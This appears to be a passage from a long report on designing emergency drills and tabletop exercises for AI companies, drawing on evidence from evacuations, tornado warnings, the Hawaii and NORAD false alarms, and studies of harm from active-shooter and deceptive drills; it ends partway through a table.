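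Some evidence favours lifelike surroundings. In *Mixed reality drills of indoor earthquake safety*, nine people practised taking safety actions in an earthquake, first in an ordinary room and then with simulated damage added to what they saw. They took 13.2 seconds on average in the ordinary room and 16.9 seconds with the damage. When the system also guided them, they took 9.6 seconds. The slower time may be a more accurate estimate of how people would do in a real earthquake, where damage gets in their way, so it does not necessarily mean the realistic drill was worse. The faster time with guidance is harder to interpret, because guidance may not be available in a real earthquake and the participants had already practised. The experiment measured speed within the drills, so it does not show that practising among simulated debris helps people do better in a real earthquake.

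Sights and sounds therefore seem worth reproducing when they affect what people can notice or do. Falling debris, for example, blocks a path, and smoke hides an exit sign. For an engineer on call, the equivalents are the actual wording of the alert, the real log viewer with its thousands of irrelevant lines, and a chat channel with twelve people asking questions at once. A siren in the meeting room or an actor playing a weeping customer would add drama without making the diagnosis more realistic, and frightening effects can harm participants. A company with a limited budget should copy the decisions first, then the tools, and then the atmosphere if it has money left.

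### What a tabletop exercise can teach

A tabletop exercise has almost no physical realism, but it can reproduce well the decisions that a real incident requires. Participants can argue about whether to withdraw a model with only half the evidence, and a facilitator can compress a three-week incident into an afternoon. Whether participants later make better decisions in a real incident is largely unknown.

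Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, drew lessons from 25 exercises they ran for 743 trainees, mostly undergraduates. Their software delivers injects automatically and gives teams simplified versions of real tools, such as an email client and a firewall. It can also make later events depend on what a team does, such as whether it blocks an internet address. Trainees consistently reported that the tools made the exercises more realistic. The instructors thought most of the learning happened in the discussion afterwards, and trainees wanted more time for it.

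This is useful advice from experienced people, but it rests on questionnaires completed after the exercises and on discussions among eight instructors. Nobody checked how the trainees handled a later incident. Other evidence from cybersecurity teaching is weaker still. In *AgentBnB*, Anwar and Liu (2025) had four graduate students try an exercise in which AI models play the participant's teammates, but the knowledge quiz was so easy that it could hardly have detected an improvement. The students liked the format, but people can enjoy an exercise and learn little from it. The pilots in the Netherlands rated both kinds of practice close to the maximum for interest and enjoyment, although one kind prepared them far better.

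Anwar and Liu also list common weaknesses of tabletop exercises. Organisers rely on fixed scripts, which make events predictable. They often ask one person to play several roles, such as technical lead, lawyer and executive, so nobody experiences the friction between these roles. They also tend to leave out how departments depend on each other. Better design can fix all of these weaknesses. For an AI company, the simplest way to fix the second is to have its own lawyer take part in the exercise.

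A discussion can also hide disagreement. About 70% of the survivors interviewed for NIST said they had known the evacuation procedures, but their descriptions of those procedures varied widely. Some thought they should wait in the hallway for instructions, some that they should walk down a few flights and wait, and others that they should meet outside for a head count. In a meeting, everyone would probably have gone along with the first confident answer. A facilitator can reveal such disagreement by asking participants to write down, before anyone speaks, who may order the model taken offline and whom they would call first. This takes about ten minutes, and differing answers are a useful result.

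### From "we would revoke access" to revoking it

The main thing a tabletop exercise cannot teach is how to carry out what people have agreed to do. In the card game on which Anwar and Liu based their exercise, a player chooses a procedure, such as examining the logs, and then rolls a twenty-sided die. The procedure works on a roll of 11 or more, so before any bonuses it succeeds half the time. The die replaces all the work between choosing an action and completing it. An ordinary discussion usually doesn't include even this chance of failure, because when somebody says "we would revoke access", the facilitator moves on as if the action had succeeded.

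Doing what that short sentence describes is a long job. Someone has to find out which credentials the suspect account holds, including any keys it created for automated programs. Someone with the necessary permission has to be awake and able to log in. Changing a password may leave existing sessions open, so the intruder can stay connected. A training job, or the tool the responders are using, may depend on the same credential. At any of these points, the team may discover something that nobody mentioned in the discussion, just as people in the towers discovered the corridors when they were already on the stairs.

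A company can narrow this gap without turning every discussion into a functional exercise. Each time a participant says "we would", the facilitator writes the sentence down. At the end, the group picks the two or three actions the plan most depends on, and the people responsible carry them out that day with a test account and the real tools while someone times them. If an engineer needs forty minutes for a task the group assumed would take five, the group should revisit its earlier decisions, because some may have depended on the shorter time. Live tests on systems that customers use need separate preparation.

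### Writing a scenario that demands diagnosis

Many tabletop exercises begin with the facilitator announcing what has happened, which removes the stage at which people in the World Trade Center lost time. Averill and colleagues found that signs of trouble led people to look for more information, then prepare to leave, and only then go. At least 70% of survivors in each tower talked with others before leaving. *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications* describes an unannounced drill at an underground station, where evacuation took up to nine minutes when people heard only an alarm, and between one and seven when they also got spoken announcements, directions from staff or information on displays. A facilitator who opens with "someone has stolen the model weights" gives participants the clear announcement, whereas real responders are more likely to get only the alarm.

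Organisers should therefore tell participants that an exercise is taking place, but not what type of incident it involves. The first evidence should fit several explanations, at least one of them harmless. If every exercise is a theft, participants will learn to conclude "theft" without looking, and will be wrong when a real alert comes from a faulty backup. The cause, timing and affected system should also change from one exercise to the next, as the failures did for the pilots who landed safely.

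Participants should use the company's real contact list and call the numbers on it, since a list can look complete and still contain the number of someone who has left. In each exercise, the organisers should also declare one important person unreachable, preferably the one everyone turns to, and see whether anyone takes over. Half of Gershon and colleagues' respondents had not felt confident about leaving their building without directions from fire or security staff, and about a third left in a crowd led by someone who had taken charge on the spot.

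The table applies these rules to the tabletop exercise described at the start, in which a large amount of data leaves the company's servers overnight. The details are invented.

| Time | Predictable version | Version that demands diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The facilitator announces that a hacker has stolen model weights and names the account used | An automatic alert reports that outgoing traffic at 2:10 a.m. was four times the usual level |
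| 10 minutes | The group discusses what to do, and someone says "we would revoke access" | The data went to a cloud account that nobody recognises. The head of infrastructure, who would know, is unreachable |
| 25 minutes | A journalist calls, and the press officer drafts a statement | A researcher says that she copied some files that night, but her copy explains only a third of the traffic |
| 40 minutes | The facilitator confirms that the hacker has lost access | Full logs will take another hour. Cutting off the account now would stop a training run. The group must decide, and an engineer then revokes a test credential with the real tool |
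| End | The group agrees that the plan worked | The facilitator reveals the cause, and the group looks for the first moment at which it could have known |

In the second version, the organisers choose the true cause beforehand. It could be a thief using the researcher's credentials, a contractor's badly configured backup, or a second research team that moved its files without telling anyone. All three can share the same first 25 minutes. After that, the evidence should depend on what the group asks for, so a group that never requests the destination account's records never sees them. Three causes, three opening alerts and two choices of absent person give 18 exercises from one set of materials. Vykopal and colleagues found that running a well-specified scenario again for a new group took little extra effort.

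They also found that exercises can stall when trainees miss an action that the designer considered obvious. Organisers therefore need a second way to deliver each essential piece of evidence, such as a call from the cloud provider if nobody has contacted it after half an hour. They should also expect an exercise of this kind to look worse than a scripted one. The pilots with varied practice took longer to identify failures during practice, so a manager who judged the two groups on those results would have chosen the wrong training. Such exercises suit responders who already know the fixed procedures, because someone who is still looking for the revocation tool cannot give much thought to whether to use it.

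## How often to drill: complacency, false alarms and drills mistaken for real events

Regular practice slows forgetting, but frequent drills also cause problems, which people tend to call complacency even though they arise in different ways. Staff may stop responding to an alarm that has never signalled a real emergency, or they may respond but go through the drill without thinking. If staff do well, leaders may conclude that the company is ready and stop looking for weaknesses. Holding fewer drills might make people take alarms more seriously, but it would not make a dull drill more useful or leaders less overconfident.

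### Whether people stop answering alarms

The cry-wolf effect is people's tendency to respond less to alarms after repeated false ones. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote about it in 1984, and many people who work on weather safety believe it leads to deaths. Tornado warnings are useful for studying it because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of their receiving a tornado warning and asked what they had done in response. A county's actual false alarm rate predicted whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. Perhaps people learn from false alarms without keeping count, or perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some other way. People also disagreed about what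 counts as a false alarm, and some included tornadoes that missed their own property.

A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States. Neither the false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a respondent's county predicted whether they had taken protective action. On average, 87% or 88% of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where all of them had been false. Yet respondents overestimated how accurate the warnings were. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, possibly because people who follow warnings closely notice more of the false ones.

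Earlier research is also mixed. Trainor and colleagues cite studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found no cry-wolf effect. But Lim and colleagues describe work by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, who found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for tornado strength and warning length. Casualties matter more than survey answers, but they are indirect evidence, because casualty figures don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

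In 2022, a committee of the Texas House of Representatives investigated the shooting at a primary school in Uvalde and concluded that frequent security alerts had made staff less vigilant. Most of the alerts were about real police chases in the area, rather than drills or false alarms, but they seldom required anyone at the school to do much. Because the committee investigated after the shooting, it could not establish what staff would have done if they had received fewer alerts.

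The cry-wolf effect is probably real but less regular than the fable suggests, and an on-call engineer may be more prone to it than a householder. Lim and colleagues report that, in laboratory research, people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought a real danger was. Trainor and colleagues point out that the National Weather Service has no routine way of telling the public that a warning was false, so householders can go on overestimating its accuracy. An engineer who opens an alert usually knows within minutes whether it mattered, and after a few hundred alerts has a fairly good idea of how often they matter.

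Most of this evidence concerns false warnings, and drills may work differently. Gwynne and colleagues warn that more frequent evacuation drills may bring diminishing benefits and eventually worsen performance, as people come to associate the alarm with drills. But somebody notices when an engineer fails to answer a drill, which isn't true when a family ignores a warning to shelter in its basement. A company that follows up every missed drill might therefore strengthen the habit of answering.

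### The odds that an alarm is real

Suppose one channel carries twelve unannounced, unlabeled drills and one real alarm a year. Any given alarm then has a 1 in 13 chance of being real, or about 8%. If staff responded to alarms at that same rate, they would probably miss the real one.

Even if only 8% of alarms are real, a quick response is usually worth making. Answering every alarm is worthwhile if the harm prevented in the one real case outweighs the time and disruption of responding thirteen times. If an engineer needs five minutes to open and check an alert, thirteen checks take about an hour, which is little compared with giving a thief an extra day. Withdrawing a model from customers thirteen times to be right once would be unreasonable. Staff should therefore check every alarm, and take disruptive steps only when they find a reason to.

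Marking the drills improves the odds, but how much depends on what else the channel carries. The table uses invented figures of ten automated false alarms a week on the general alert channel and five false alarms a year on a channel that staff reserve for alerts a person has already checked.

| Arrangement, with twelve drills and one real alarm a year | Chance that an alarm not marked as a drill is real |
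|---|---|
| No false alarms, no drills marked | 1 in 13 (8%) |
| No false alarms, ten of the twelve drills marked | 1 in 3 (33%) |
| No false alarms, all drills marked | Certain |
| General alert channel, no drills marked | 1 in 533 (0.2%) |
| General alert channel, all drills marked | 1 in 521 (0.2%) |
| Reserved channel, all drills marked | 1 in 6 (17%) |

Marking drills as drills solves the problem on a quiet channel, where they are its only cause, but makes almost no difference on the general channel, which carries 520 false alarms and only twelve drills. An AI company whose engineers ignore alerts should therefore check its monitoring rules before blaming its drills. A reserved channel adds a risk, however, because the person who screens alerts before they reach it may dismiss the real one or take an hour to get to it.

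Marking a drill also makes it less realistic. If drills have their own ringtone or paging account, nobody can confuse them with an emergency, but staff practise with a signal they will never hear in one, and the company does not find out whether the real signal reaches them. Sending the usual alert with the word "exercise" at the start still tests the real route. The engineer only misses having to decide whether to believe the alert, and engineers can practise that in a tabletop exercise with ambiguous evidence.

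Another option is to show the word only after the engineer acknowledges the alert. The company can then measure how quickly people answer when they don't know it is a drill. The uncertainty lasts only seconds, although the odds are still 1 in 13 while the phone is ringing.

### Drills that become routine

*School Fire Drills*, by Jonathan Lund, a fire officer in Des Moines, Iowa, describes how people stop thinking about a drill they have done too often. Lund calculated that most pupils in the city go through about 120 fire drills by the time they leave school, and he wrote that drills in many districts "have become perfunctory". He took up the subject partly because his wife, a teacher, complained that unannounced drills interrupted her classes and might be dangerous during a science experiment. The fire department only required schools to send in a report form after each drill.

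Lund feared that pupils would come to treat every alarm as a drill, and there was a precedent. When a school in Collinwood, Ohio, caught fire in 1908, many pupils and teachers thought the bells meant another drill, and 172 children and three adults died. The school had never used its fire escapes in drills, so it is impossible to say how many deaths the misunderstanding caused. Unlike people who ignore an alarm, those who mistake a fire for a drill may still leave the building, but calmly and by the usual route, even if the fire is there.

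Lund proposed announcing drills in advance and combining them with a short lesson on fire safety. This would avoid ruined experiments and give pupils something new to learn, but he recommended a pilot because nobody in Des Moines had tried it. If all drills were announced, schools would also no longer test how people respond to an unexpected alarm.

A short drill can be worth running even if it bores everyone, because it can find faults. Lund cites an article in a fire engineering magazine, according to which the public sees alarm tests as interruptions while the industry uses them to check that the system works. A test may reveal a broken bell or a stuck door. At an AI company, a drill may reveal that the paging system still calls someone who no longer works there, or that a software update has locked the lawyers out of the backup channel.

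It makes sense to test equipment often without involving everyone each time. A company can send an automatic test page to a spare phone every night and call each number on the contact list once a month. Drills for people can then be less frequent and include something they haven't seen before.

### Drills as reassurance

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that organisations write some emergency plans for disasters they have little idea how to control. Such plans mainly reassure the public, and sometimes the organisations themselves, that someone is managing the danger. A drill can serve the same purpose, especially if the organisers choose a scenario the team is sure to handle.

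Nobody can tell from a record that a drill took place whether it was useful or only reassuring. The Des Moines form had this weakness, and so does the survey question about whether AI companies had held a live drill in the past year. Executives and boards should ask what went wrong in each exercise and whether anyone has fixed it. If a year of exercises has produced no failed step, no wrong number and no argument about who was in charge, the scenarios were probably too easy.

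### Exercises that set off real alarms

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. It ended, "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The state's emergency management agency had been running a drill, and the employee whose job was to send the alert believed the attack was real.

In *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018), Nicole McGinnis, an official at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, told a Senate committee what investigators had found. The recording that started the drill contained the words "EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE", but also the text of a live alert, including "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The drill took place during a change of shift. The night supervisor mentioned it to the day supervisor only minutes beforehand and gave no written notice. The day supervisor thought the night shift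 would run it, so he was not in the room.

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's procedures let one person send a missile alert alone. According to McGinnis, nobody else on duty thought the attack was real, so requiring a second officer to approve the alert would have stopped it. The checklist also had no steps for correcting a false alert. According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alarm was false, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the systems that had carried the alert.

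In Hawaii, a person misunderstood an exercise, whereas on 9 November 1979 simulated data got into a live system. Screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian organisation that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass attack with more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. The staff could not tell at once that it was a simulation and correctly began their alert procedure. In a report forwarded in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that they found out because the satellites and radars that should have seen the missiles were working normally and showed nothing. Officers noticed inconsistencies within about a minute and ruled out an attack in less than six. By then, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had been launched, and the president's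 airborne command post took off without him.

According to the National Security Archive, the computers were being tested with software that simulated an attack, and its output somehow reached the live display. Press reports at the time blamed someone for loading a training tape by mistake, which the Archive considers a distortion. NORAD's investigators never settled the cause. Hartinger (1980), the commander, told the head of the Air Force that four months of work had failed to reproduce the fault, and that the cause could have been human error, computer error or both.

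Brown told Carter that the episode was on the whole reassuring, because people had used good judgement and independent sensors had exposed the error. He also wrote that a new rule had made a recurrence impossible by barring anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The independent sensors had indeed worked, but in June 1980 NORAD sent out two more false warnings, and another kind of test had helped cause them.

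GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, explains how a routine line check turned into a report of a mass attack. To check its lines to other command posts, NORAD regularly sent them missile warnings that listed zero missiles. A faulty component began to replace some of the zeros with other digits. NORAD afterwards gave its line checks a completely different format and required its commander to release every outgoing warning. According to GAO, it also spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software, so that nobody would need to test on the live system.

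### Keeping a drill apart from an emergency

These cases suggest four safeguards, which cost an AI company very little compared with a false announcement that someone has stolen its model.

The company should agree that every exercise message begins with the word "exercise" and that the phrase marking a real emergency never appears in exercise material. WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reported that the FCC responded to the Hawaii alert by recommending that emergency workers stop saying "This is not a drill" during drills. Organisers should also avoid making a mock notice by filling a real template with invented details, because a small error could turn it into a real notice, as with NORAD's line checks.

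A control cell of two or three people should run the exercise. They know the scenario, take no part in the response and can tell anyone who calls whether an odd event belongs to the exercise. They should notify the supervisors of every affected shift in writing and avoid running the exercise during a shift change. They should also keep a list of all the simulated alerts and false data, and remove them afterwards. Staff need the control cell's phone number in advance, because an intruder could delay the response by labelling a message "exercise" and including a phone number that the intruder answers.

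Anyone should be able to end the exercise with a stop phrase, such as "Stop exercise, real incident". A real attack can begin during a drill, and everyone will be inclined to explain it as part of the scenario, as people did with the bells at Collinwood. Nobody should have to prove the incident is real before using the phrase, because a needless stop wastes an afternoon's work at most.

During an exercise, a member of the control cell should check every message before it leaves the company, including calls to government contacts and notices to customers. Where possible, the exercise should use a copy of the mailing system that cannot deliver to outside addresses. A second approval makes sense in real incidents too, since a customer notice can nearly always wait two minutes, and staff then practise the procedure they will actually use. Hawaii's agency had to work out how to correct its false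 alert while people were looking for shelter, so the control cell should draft a correction before the exercise begins and name the person who will send it, through the same channels as the mistaken message.

### How often each role should practise

The risk that people will start ignoring alarms depends on how many alarms they receive, not on how often they practise. An engineer can start a ten-minute solo drill at the beginning of an on-call week without an alarm, so fifty of these a year add nothing to the alert channel. If only four team drills a year use the real alarm, and there is one real incident and no false alarms, one alarm in five is real even when drill alarms aren't marked as drills. With twelve such drills, it would be one in thirteen.

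The proposed schedule below takes the intervals suggested earlier for skills that fade and adjusts them to what each person would have to do.

| Role | Practice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On-call engineers | Solo run each on-call week, team drill every three months | They carry out fixed steps, which people forget quickly |
| Incident commanders and deputies | The same team drills, and two tabletop exercises a year with different causes | They need new cases to judge more than repetition |
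| Lawyers and press officers on call | Every second team drill, and a test call every three months | They seldom use the procedure, and organisers tend to forget them |
| Executives who can order a model withdrawn | Two tabletop exercises a year, and a test call every three months | Their part is short, but the response may stall without them |
| Other staff | Once on joining, then once a year | They need to know how to report a problem and how to check whether an alert is an exercise |

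Real work can replace some drills. An engineer who rolls back a faulty release every month gains little from drilling that procedure, and a team that handled a serious incident last week can skip its next drill if it has reviewed what happened.

### When another drill adds nothing

A run of drills without mistakes is weak evidence that a team can stop drilling. If a procedure has a hidden fault that shows up in one drill out of five, a team has about an even chance (0.8³ = 51%) of getting through three drills without seeing it. Even after twelve drills without a fault, the true rate could still be as high as 22% per drill (at 95% confidence). Twelve drills take three years at four a year, and by then the company will have replaced much of what it was testing.

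When results stop improving, as they did at about 80% in the New York school district, repeating the same drill is unlikely to help. The company should change the procedure or the scenario before it schedules another drill.

A company can also test whether it is drilling too often. It could randomly assign half of its on-call engineers to a solo run every week and the other half to one every month, and compare the two groups in the next team drill. If the monthly group does as well, the weekly runs are probably unnecessary, although with ten people in each group the comparison would detect only a large difference.

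The company can check for the cry-wolf effect in the records its paging system already keeps. If engineers take longer to acknowledge real alerts after drills become more frequent, and the number of false alarms has not changed, the drills are the likely cause. These records time every response to the second, whereas weather researchers have to ask people weeks later what they did about a warning.

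## How drills harm people, and when surprise or deception is justified

A drill can frighten people, injure them or damage their standing at work, even if it teaches the right steps and leaves their trust in the alarm intact. Researchers have mostly studied fear, and mostly in American schools, where active-shooter drills are now almost universal. At Congress's request, the National Academies committee reviewed how these drills affect mental health. It found about two dozen studies, most of them weak, and their results were mixed.

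### What surveys of pupils found

On average, drills seem to make people feel better prepared but also more fearful or anxious. Individuals differ a great deal, and between 10% and 65% of pupils reacted badly, depending on the study. The two ends of that range appear to come from very different surveys. In one Midwestern district, 10% of about 1,250 pupils reported more fear, worry or confusion after their teachers had calmly talked them through how to respond to a dangerous intruder. In a national text-message poll, 815 people aged 14 to 24 described in their own words any drills they remembered, sometimes from years before. About half wrote that drills had made them feel unsafe or scared, and another 15% mentioned feelings such as sadness or helplessness.

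Of these studies, only Zhe and Nickerson's had a control group, and that study found no difference in anxiety. They used a well-tested anxiety questionnaire, which few other researchers did, but their 74 pupils were too few to reliably detect anything but a fairly large effect. The committee calculated that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups' average anxiety only if it was at least 0.66 standard deviations (a Cohen's d of 0.66). A difference that large would leave the average child in the drill group more anxious than about 75% of the control group.

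Researchers comparing two groups of n pupils each have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations, or about 0.65 with 37 pupils in each group. If the drill had raised anxiety by 0.3 standard deviations, the study would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it. An average can also hide serious harm to a few children. If a drill raised anxiety by a full standard deviation in one child out of ten and did not affect the others, the average would rise by only 0.1, and researchers would need about 3,100 children to detect it. Zhe and Nickerson's result is good evidence that a calm drill does not badly frighten most children, but weak evidence about how it affects a vulnerable minority.

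Schildkraut and her colleagues surveyed far more pupils. In three of their four studies that asked about safety, pupils felt less safe at school after two lockdown drills, although they were more confident that they knew what to do. In the fourth, a single drill made no difference to how safe pupils felt. Pupils can feel both better prepared and less safe because learning how to hide from a gunman also reminds them that an attack is possible.

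The same team found conflicting results on fear. Among about 10,000 pupils, fear and the perceived risk of a shooting fell after two drills, but pupils reported staying at home or avoiding class out of fear more often. Among about 300 high-school pupils, the perceived risk of becoming a victim rose after one drill and fear did not change. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not match each pupil's answers from before and after the drills, and some of the changes may only reflect who responded each time.

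In the 2023 national survey of 1,020 teachers, 69% said drills made no difference to how safe they felt, while 20% felt safer and 12% less safe. Some 29% knew of pupils who had experienced trauma or heightened anxiety and stress after a drill. The share of pupils affected could be much lower, because a teacher with 150 pupils counts towards the 29% if they know of just one case. Teachers were more likely to report such cases if their school's drills had more realistic elements. Only one in ten said their school offered pupils mental health support afterwards.

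### Twenty-seven million posts

The most alarming figures come from a study of social media by ElSherief and colleagues (2021), a collaboration between the Georgia Institute of Technology and Everytown, which campaigns against gun violence. Campaign volunteers supplied the dates of drills, and the researchers found posts connected to 114 of the schools. They collected more than 27 million Twitter posts, and some Reddit posts, from the 90 days before and after each drill. They then used software trained on Reddit forums about depression, anxiety and stress to look for similar language in the posts.

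After the drills, language associated with depression rose by 39% and language associated with stress and anxiety by 42%. Words about health problems rose by 23% and words about death by 22%. The increases lasted the full 90 days. The committee found no other study that had tried to follow reactions for that long.

These percentages measure changes in language relative to the level before the drill. If the software had flagged 50 of every thousand posts before a drill, a 39% rise would bring the number to about 70. Everytown's *The Impact of Active Shooter Drills in Schools* (2020) nevertheless refers to "increases in depression (39%)", which sounds like a count of people who had become ill.

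The committee objected that campaigners had chosen the schools, where people may have been unusually upset about drills, and that the researchers could not be sure who had written the posts. Everytown's *Impacts of Active Shooter Drills in Schools* (2020), a note on the study's methods, explains that about 18.2 million posts came from people who followed a school's Twitter account, and another 9.5 million were included because they were tagged with a location in the school district. About a third of the posts may therefore come from people whose only link to the school was being nearby. The researchers sorted some people into teachers, parents and students by looking for words such as "educator" or "mom" in their profiles, but many profiles contain no such word.

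The types of drill were also largely unknown. The volunteers reported whether each drill simulated an attack, but nobody defined "simulation" for them. The committee found no published analysis of whether posts changed more at schools that used simulations. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of sitting quietly in a dark classroom from that of watching an actor with a gun.

Another problem is that the study may have confused the effects of drills with other changes over time. To check that the changes were not due to chance, the researchers shuffled the 181 days around each drill a thousand times and compared the results with the real sequence. This accounts for random variation, but any steady rise over the six months would also pass the test, whatever its cause. The drills took place in 2018 and 2019, after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and during a surge of activism.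 The researchers argued that the effects of most outside events should have cancelled out because the drills fell on many different dates. A comparison with similar schools that had not just held a drill would have been more convincing. The study gives good reason to check on people weeks after a drill, but its percentages are not reliable estimates of harm.

### Who is most distressed

Temple, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *Drills or Distress?*, surveyed 2,033 young people who had just left high school. Of the 1,465 in the analysis who had been through active-shooter drills, 71% said the drills had not affected them, 18% had typically felt anxious or scared afterwards, and 11% had felt safe or relieved. The table shows how much the share who felt anxious or scared varied.

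| Group | Felt anxious or scared | Comparison group | Felt anxious or scared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 26% | Male | 8% |
| With a disability | 28% | Without | 17% |
| Probable anxiety | 25% | No probable anxiety | 15% |
| Had had suicidal thoughts | 22% | Had not | 15% |
| Six or more kinds of childhood adversity | 29% | None | 12% |

The participants were looking back over several years, and Temple and colleagues point out that anxious people may remember drills as more frightening. The researchers also measured anxiety after the drills, so the participants may not have been anxious beforehand.

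Even so, most of the distressed participants were outside the vulnerable groups, because those groups were smaller, though their risk was higher. Of the 261 participants who had felt anxious or scared, 149 did not have probable anxiety, and 84% of those who answered the question about disability had none. An organiser who excuses only people with a known condition will therefore miss most of those who need to be excused. It is better to let anyone opt out without giving a reason.

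### Three practices to avoid

The National Academies committee advised schools not to hold simulation exercises with pupils or require all staff to take part in them. It also said schools should leave out high-intensity effects such as blank gunfire and fake blood, and should never deceive pupils or staff into believing that an attack is real.

This advice rests partly on professional consensus, because no study has directly compared reactions to different types of active-shooter drill. The committee also relied on testimony and on research into how people learn. It called the idea that distress in a drill prepares people for a real attack "erroneous", since children and adults usually learn badly when they are very stressed. The direct evidence doesn't support a word that strong, but schools would need a good reason to cause distress, and nobody has shown that it helps.

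Public Health Post's *Safety or Stress?* describes a survey by Alexandra Riggs and colleagues of 108 young people recruited through emergency departments. About 65% had known about their school's drill beforehand, and more than 17% said the alarm had surprised them. According to the committee, respondents who felt anxious about drills were more likely to have been through one without knowing it was a drill. The surprise may have made them anxious, or anxious people may remember surprises better.

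The committee is less strict about timing than about deception. The US Department of Education accepts drills at an undisclosed time if people know one is coming. The committee does not favour this, but says organisers who do it must state clearly that the event is a drill. The committee accepts intense simulations for police and other emergency responders if they are held outside school hours and school staff take part only as volunteers. A guide to safety drills by Make Our Schools Safe (2026) recommends simple discussions before people practise any actions.

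Even a small detail of a drill can upset people. Some participants in the committee's listening sessions said that staff rattled door handles during lockdowns to check the locks, which distressed some children even though they had known it would happen. Observers at an AI company should consider how their tests will feel to the people being tested.

### Deceiving adults at work

The committee left out studies of drills in other workplaces, so its evidence on adults comes from school staff. In the district Schildkraut studied, staff felt as safe after two drills as before. A survey of about 300 teachers found no significant link between the number of different elements in their drills and symptoms of secondary traumatic stress. Together with the national teacher survey, these results suggest that an ordinary drill, announced as a drill, does most adults little harm.

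On 21 December 2022, supervisors at the Hawthorn Center, a state psychiatric hospital for children in Michigan, had an employee announce over the loudspeakers, as convincingly as she could, that two gunmen were in the building, according to ClickOnDetroit's *State pays $13M settlement for unannounced active shooter drill* (2024). The patients and most of the staff did not know it was a drill. Staff barricaded themselves and the children behind furniture and armed them with hairbrushes. One mental health worker planned to smash a window and jump out.

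Nobody had told the police either, so the organisers lost control of the deception as soon as somebody dialled 911. Officers from four agencies responded, and when people inside saw dozens of heavily armed officers, they took it as proof that the attack was real. Campus Safety's *Michigan to Pay $13 Million Settlement* (2024) reports that two staff members were acting as the intruders, so armed police were looking for gunmen at a building where two employees were posing as them.

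Six employees and the parents of two children filed the first lawsuit over Michigan's active-shooter drill in April 2023, according to Law & Crime's *Michigan agrees to pay $13 million over active shooter drill*. The state health department later agreed to pay $13 million to settle a class action. Each of the 50 young patients was to receive $57,000, and payments to staff would depend on an assessment of their trauma. The department said it regretted the effects but admitted no wrongdoing, and because it settled, no court ruled on whether the drill was lawful. The deception was also unnecessary by the department's own standards, since the department held active-shooter drills regularly and usually told employees and the police beforehand, according to Security Management's *Legal Report* (2024).

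Companies deceive their staff far more often with fake phishing emails, which imitate criminals' attempts to steal passwords. In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy sent employees a test email promising a $650 holiday bonus, and apologised after they objected. In August 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz apologised for a test email that falsely reported a case of Ebola on campus. The first test raised false hopes of money and the second could make people doubt a real health warning, though neither put anyone in physical danger.

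Criminals do use such lures, so a company that avoids them makes its tests less realistic. But it can still show staff examples in an announced lesson and use duller bait, such as a shared document, in the tests. A company that relies on its staff to report suspicious messages has good reason not to antagonise them.

### Drills that injure people

Drills can also cause physical injuries, even when everyone knows they are drills. The British government's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) examined ten years of reports for its *Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001). Lifeboats and their launching equipment had killed 12 professional seafarers and injured 87, all during training or testing, with experienced and qualified people doing or supervising the work. As many seafarers died this way as from falling overboard. MAIB put the 12 deaths at 16% of all deaths on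 merchant ships, although the 73 deaths it listed from other causes imply 14%.

Neither Britain nor Australia had any record of people evacuating a ship by lifeboat in an emergency over those years, though investigators knew of cases on other countries' ships. The British records therefore included people killed during lifeboat drills but nobody saved by a lifeboat. MAIB asked the International Maritime Organization to study whether ships still needed lifeboats. It had also heard that some people no longer considered the drills safe, and it worried that crews who avoided them would lack the skills they needed in a real emergency.

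Seven of the 12 deaths involved the hooks that hold the boat. A hook that the crew reset wrongly while raising the boat could open without warning at any time until the boat was next in the water, so a drill could leave the equipment more dangerous than before. In a later accident, a winch ran out of control with two people in the boat. *Failure of lifeboat winch brake on research vessel Marine Explorer*, the report on that accident, recommended that people generally stay out of lifeboats during maintenance and other non-emergency work.

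A fatal drill in Auckland shows the danger of insisting on finishing a drill. The ship's crew could not get a lifeboat back into place because the winch motor kept cutting out. New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) reported in *Container vessel "Nicolai Maersk", fatality during lifeboat drill, Auckland, 13 February 2001* that the crew ran the motor by closing a switch by hand, which bypassed the limit switches meant to stop it.

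Insurers have reported rising medical bills from injuries to school staff in active-shooter drills, and some of those injuries led to lawsuits. Most AI exercises involve little physical risk, but data-centre staff may work with high voltages, and a tired engineer may drive in at night. Seafarers' experience suggests testing equipment with nobody near it and stopping a drill if it can continue only when somebody bypasses a safeguard, for example by turning off an access control so that the exercise can end on time.

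### What surprise can and cannot test

A strong argument for no-notice drills is that an announced drill cannot show whether anyone would have noticed the emergency, because people who expect a drill at two o'clock will be watching for it. Supporters of deceptive drills argue that people behave naturally only if they believe the danger is real. Whether either argument justifies a drill depends on what the organisers want to find out.

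| What the organisers want to know | What they keep secret | When participants learn that it is an exercise |
|---|---|---|
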